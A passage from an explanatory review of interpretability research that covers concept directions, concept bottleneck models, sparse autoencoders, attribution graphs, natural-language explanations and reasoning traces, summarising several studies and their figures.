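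The direction learned for a concept also depends on the examples used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) learned directions for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", from each of two collections of labelled photographs. Most directions recognised their concept well within their own collection, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With a gradient of (3, −1), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give scores of 3 and −1, so two analysts could disagree about whether a concept counts for or against a prediction.

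### Models that predict named concepts first

Another approach is to build the concepts into the model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict a list of named concepts and then use only that list to make the final prediction. For knee X-rays, the network predicts 10 clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and uses them to grade arthritis. For bird photographs, it predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and uses them to choose among 200 species. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that entry, and the model recalculates the grade.

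The researchers can train the two halves separately, train the second half on the first half's predictions, or train both together by minimising

task error + λ × concept error

where a small λ lets the network bend the concepts to improve its final answer. The cost in accuracy varied with the task:

| Model | Wrong bird species | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
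| Bottleneck, trained together | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, one half after the other | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, halves trained separately | 24.0% | 0.435 |

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, a later paper by Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), questions whether the bird concepts mean what their names suggest. The team trained classifiers on the attributes people had marked in each photograph. The best one identified only 37.5% of the species correctly, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is above 70%.

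Part of the gap comes from the training labels. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote to remove noise, so a photograph might have the label "black legs" even if the legs are hidden. The majority-vote labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet Koh and colleagues' networks predicted the majority-vote labels with about 97% accuracy. A network can do this by recognising the species and inferring its usual attributes.

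When Saralajew and colleagues restricted each concept score to a small patch of the photograph, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, some scores for the wings, body and tail responded to the bird's head. If the score for "curved beak" reflects the species rather than the beak, a person who corrects it after looking at the beak changes something other than what they intended. The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, however, because only one person annotated each photograph and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

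*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the concepts help people decide. Each of the 705 participants classified either emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or sparrows as one of two species. Each model used six concepts and was right on eight of the ten items a participant saw.

| Support | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
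|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

On the sparrows, people with concepts did significantly better than people without any help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the label. About a third of those who could change the concepts never did. The rest were 86% accurate on the sparrows, barely significantly better than people who saw only the label (p = 0.049), although those who chose to change the concepts may also have been more motivated. The researchers had picked photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible, so the concepts were more likely to help here than in ordinary use.

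### How many concepts people can use

Six concepts are far fewer than the 112 in the original bird model. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied longer lists with 125 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example images for each class. The concept explanations were weighted sums, in which a bed might add 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table might subtract 1.5.

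For each of ten photographs, participants who were given concepts marked which ones were present. The screen used their answers to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes, and participants then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. The accuracy figures below for the concept groups are based on the scene with the highest calculated score.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts that people recognised | Correct predictions of the model |
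|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which correct answers about the concepts would lead to the model's prediction, so a perfect observer would have scored 100%. The missing 35 points or so come from mistakes in recognising the concepts, not from the explanation's fit to the model. Going from 8 to 32 concepts made people slower and less observant but hardly changed the accuracy of the result. The advantage over example images was also small compared with the variation between participants, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 22 to 30 points.

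Participants then saw how many of the model's predictions each version explained and chose the length they preferred. Twenty-eight percent chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts. This limit is based mainly on preference, because nobody attempted the task with more than 32. At the slowest group's pace of about 1.4 seconds per concept, checking all 112 bird attributes would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph.

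The same paper raises a problem that shortening the list can't solve. An explanation of "bathroom" that mentions a toilet and a shower is accurate only if the network can detect them. When Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a network's activations, many concepts were harder to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. All five top concepts for "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The explanation may therefore list things that tend to be in bathrooms instead of things the network used.

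### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV and concept bottlenecks both need a list of concepts in advance, so they can't find one that nobody thought of. A sparse autoencoder first finds candidate concepts, which are named afterward. SPINE, an early example, turned each word embedding into a vector with only a few nonzero numbers. Researchers now apply the same idea to the activations of language models.

A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has units by storing them in overlapping directions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the calculation that separates them:

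1. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list, f = σ(Wx + b). The function σ sets most of the entries to zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by a learned direction, called a dictionary item, and adds up the results (plus a constant) to get x̂, an approximation of x.
3. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries).

For example, a dictionary containing (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) can describe x = (2, 1) exactly with its first two items. The third alone, multiplied by 2.2, gives (1.76, 1.32), with a squared error of 0.16. If the penalty per item, λ, is 0.5, the loss is 1 with two items and 0.16 + 0.5 = 0.66 with one, so training favours the shorter description although it is less exact. Short linear explanations involve the same trade-off between length and accuracy.

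A person or a language model names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. If a feature responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and the Forth Bridge, its label might be "bridges". These labels are guesses, and the strongest examples can fail to show what the feature responds to when it activates weakly.

The size of the dictionary and the number of active items vary widely:

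- He and colleagues used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 items for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with an average of 80 or 160 active items per token (a word or part of a word).
- The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an autoencoder with 16 million items for GPT-4's activations. About 7% of the items never became active, compared with up to 90% in large dictionaries trained without special measures.
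- In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), five methods used about 32 active items per token on Pythia-160M, an even smaller model. They reproduced between 84% and 96% of the variation in its activations.

In that last comparison, the method with the most accurate reconstruction scored lowest on one of two measures of agreement between dictionaries from different training runs, at 0.51 compared with 0.82 for the least accurate method. Two researchers could therefore study the same model and name different items.

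A good reconstruction can also omit something the model's predictions depend on. He et al. replaced the real activations with the reconstructed ones and measured how much worse the language model predicted text. Allowing more active items usually improved the predictions but barely changed the share of variation reproduced.

Labels need a separate test for accuracy. One method gives a label to a language model, asks it to predict how strongly the item will activate on new passages, and compares the prediction with the actual activations. When OpenAI had GPT-4 label and score the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL this way in 2023, just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Dictionary items are usually easier to describe than neurons.

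An item may also have a plausible label that misses most of what the model is doing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) makes this argument with a simplified model of the activations during reasoning:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here, v₁ is a stable direction that accompanies reasoning, and g varies randomly across k − 1 other directions, with a variance of 1/(k − 1) in each. Suppose a and b are both 1 and there are 100 other directions. The component in each of them is typically about 0.1, so an autoencoder that keeps only the largest entry will keep v₁ and discard the rest, even though the discarded components make up half of the total squared length on average. A researcher might then label v₁ "reasoning" when it reflects only a habit of phrasing, such as "let me think". The calculation shows how this mistake could arise, but it doesn't measure how often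 it happens.

Changing a feature and observing the model's behaviour is a stronger test of the feature's name than reading examples that activate it. He et al. found features that were active when Qwen3 models refused requests, and strengthening selected ones made the models refuse more. But they counted any response containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so a feature that only produced apologies would also have passed.

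### Pruning a graph of influences

Eighty active items are far easier to read than thousands of raw activations, but they cover only one token in one layer. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so a prompt of 20 tokens would activate about 80 × 28 × 20 = 44,800 items. To learn how the model reached its answer, a researcher must also consider how the items affect one another, and 44,800 items form about a billion pairs.

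An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences, with a node for each active item and an arrow for each effect of one item on another. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. They also released models that span several layers and make this kind of analysis easier.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a method for drawing and pruning such graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They ignore the signs of the arrows and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If A is the table of rescaled arrows, the influence along paths of every length is

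A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If 60% of the influence on "Austin" comes from a node labelled "Texas", and 70% of the influence on "Texas" comes from "Dallas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" contributes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The program ranks the nodes by their total influence on the answer and removes the weakest.

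With the default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while reducing the behaviour the graph explains by only about 20%. A graph of 3,000 nodes would still have 300, nearly ten times the longest list in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study. To make the graph readable, the researchers group related nodes by hand, combining several about Texas, for example, but someone has to decide which nodes belong together. Pruning could also remove many weak influences that point the same way. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

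### Explanations in ordinary language

Most people would find a paragraph easier to read than a graph. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that recommends changing a patient's medication and explains why with the scores age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. They argue that a clinician needs to know why the recommendation makes medical sense, and propose that language models write explanations suited to the reader's knowledge. They based their design principles on work with six nursing staff and interviews with six AI experts.

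A language model given those three scores could write that weak kidneys clear the drug more slowly, so the patient needs a lower dose. This may be medically sound but still misdescribe why the predictive model gave its output. The score shows only that kidney function raised the output, and the predictive model might have learned to associate poor kidney function with a hospital that prescribes low doses. The explanation would then be like the clerk's sentence about moving house, except that its medical content makes the error harder to notice. Meske and colleagues mention keeping explanations faithful as a governance question but did not test it.

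Rewording an attribution can also lose information. In Hong and Roth's experiment, most of the benefit of quoting the most influential sentence disappeared when a language model rewrote the evidence as smoother prose.

Other researchers skip attribution and translate activations directly. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They could check the answers because they had trained specific facts or tendencies into the models under study. On all four main tasks, the best translators matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals. This is encouraging for questions with known answers, but when nobody knows the answer, a translator can produce a guess that reads as fluently as a correct answer, and readers can't easily tell which they have.

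Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like an explanation, but its main purpose is to improve the answer, and Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found that the two purposes can conflict. They trained four small language models on questions about which events happened at the same time, using different kinds of reasoning text:

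- the original reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a larger model
- summaries of R1's reasoning
- explanations of R1's answers written afterwards
- short, correct derivations produced by an algorithm

GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and explanations. R1's original reasoning led to the highest accuracy in three of the four small models, and the correct derivations led to lower accuracy than the summaries or explanations.

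People's ratings suggested the opposite. The researchers recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, and each person rated five examples on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper's introduction gives the total as 125 people.

| Reasoning text | "I could follow each step without confusion" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| R1's original reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
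| Correct derivations | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The paper concludes that developers should use reasoning text to improve models and write separate explanations for people. The results support the first recommendation better than the second. Participants rated whether the reasoning fitted the facts in the question, which doesn't show whether it describes how the model reached its answer. A summary that people find easy to follow could leave out the step that mattered. R1's reasoning is also much longer than the derivations, so the results don't separate the effects of length and style.

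### When there is no word for it

All these methods describe features in words, but people may not have words for everything a model represents. Kim and colleagues describe an explanation as a translation from the model's activation space into a space of human concepts, and accept that it may leave parts of the model unexplained.

The bird audit fits this view, since the networks identified about twice as many species as the named attributes seem to support. But it is weak evidence that the words don't exist, because the annotations are noisy and the attribute list omits things birdwatchers can describe, such as a bird's posture. The size of the dictionaries doesn't settle the question either. People can combine words to describe far more than 16 million things, even though no language has 16 million common words.

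People could try to learn useful concepts that a model has and they lack. Kim and colleagues suggested that explaining a superhuman network might help people improve their own abilities, and Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tried this with the chess program AlphaZero. They extracted concept directions from the program, chose positions that illustrated them, and showed these to four grandmasters. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying the examples than before. The grandmasters learned from the positions without a definition, which suggests that people can use a concept before it has a name. Four players are too few to show how reliably this works, and these four were among the best in the world.

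There is also some evidence that concept-based explanations help ordinary users. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Das and colleagues in which people played a game alone, then with these explanations, then alone again. The explanations improved how well people later played alone, though each group had only 15 people.

Learning a new concept takes time, and even a defined word like "windy" slowed people down in Lage and colleagues' experiments. This matters more for some readers than for others. A chess player who will see the same pattern for years can reasonably spend time studying dozens of positions to learn it. But a loan applicant who receives one decision would have to learn the concept before she could read the explanation, and might never use it again.
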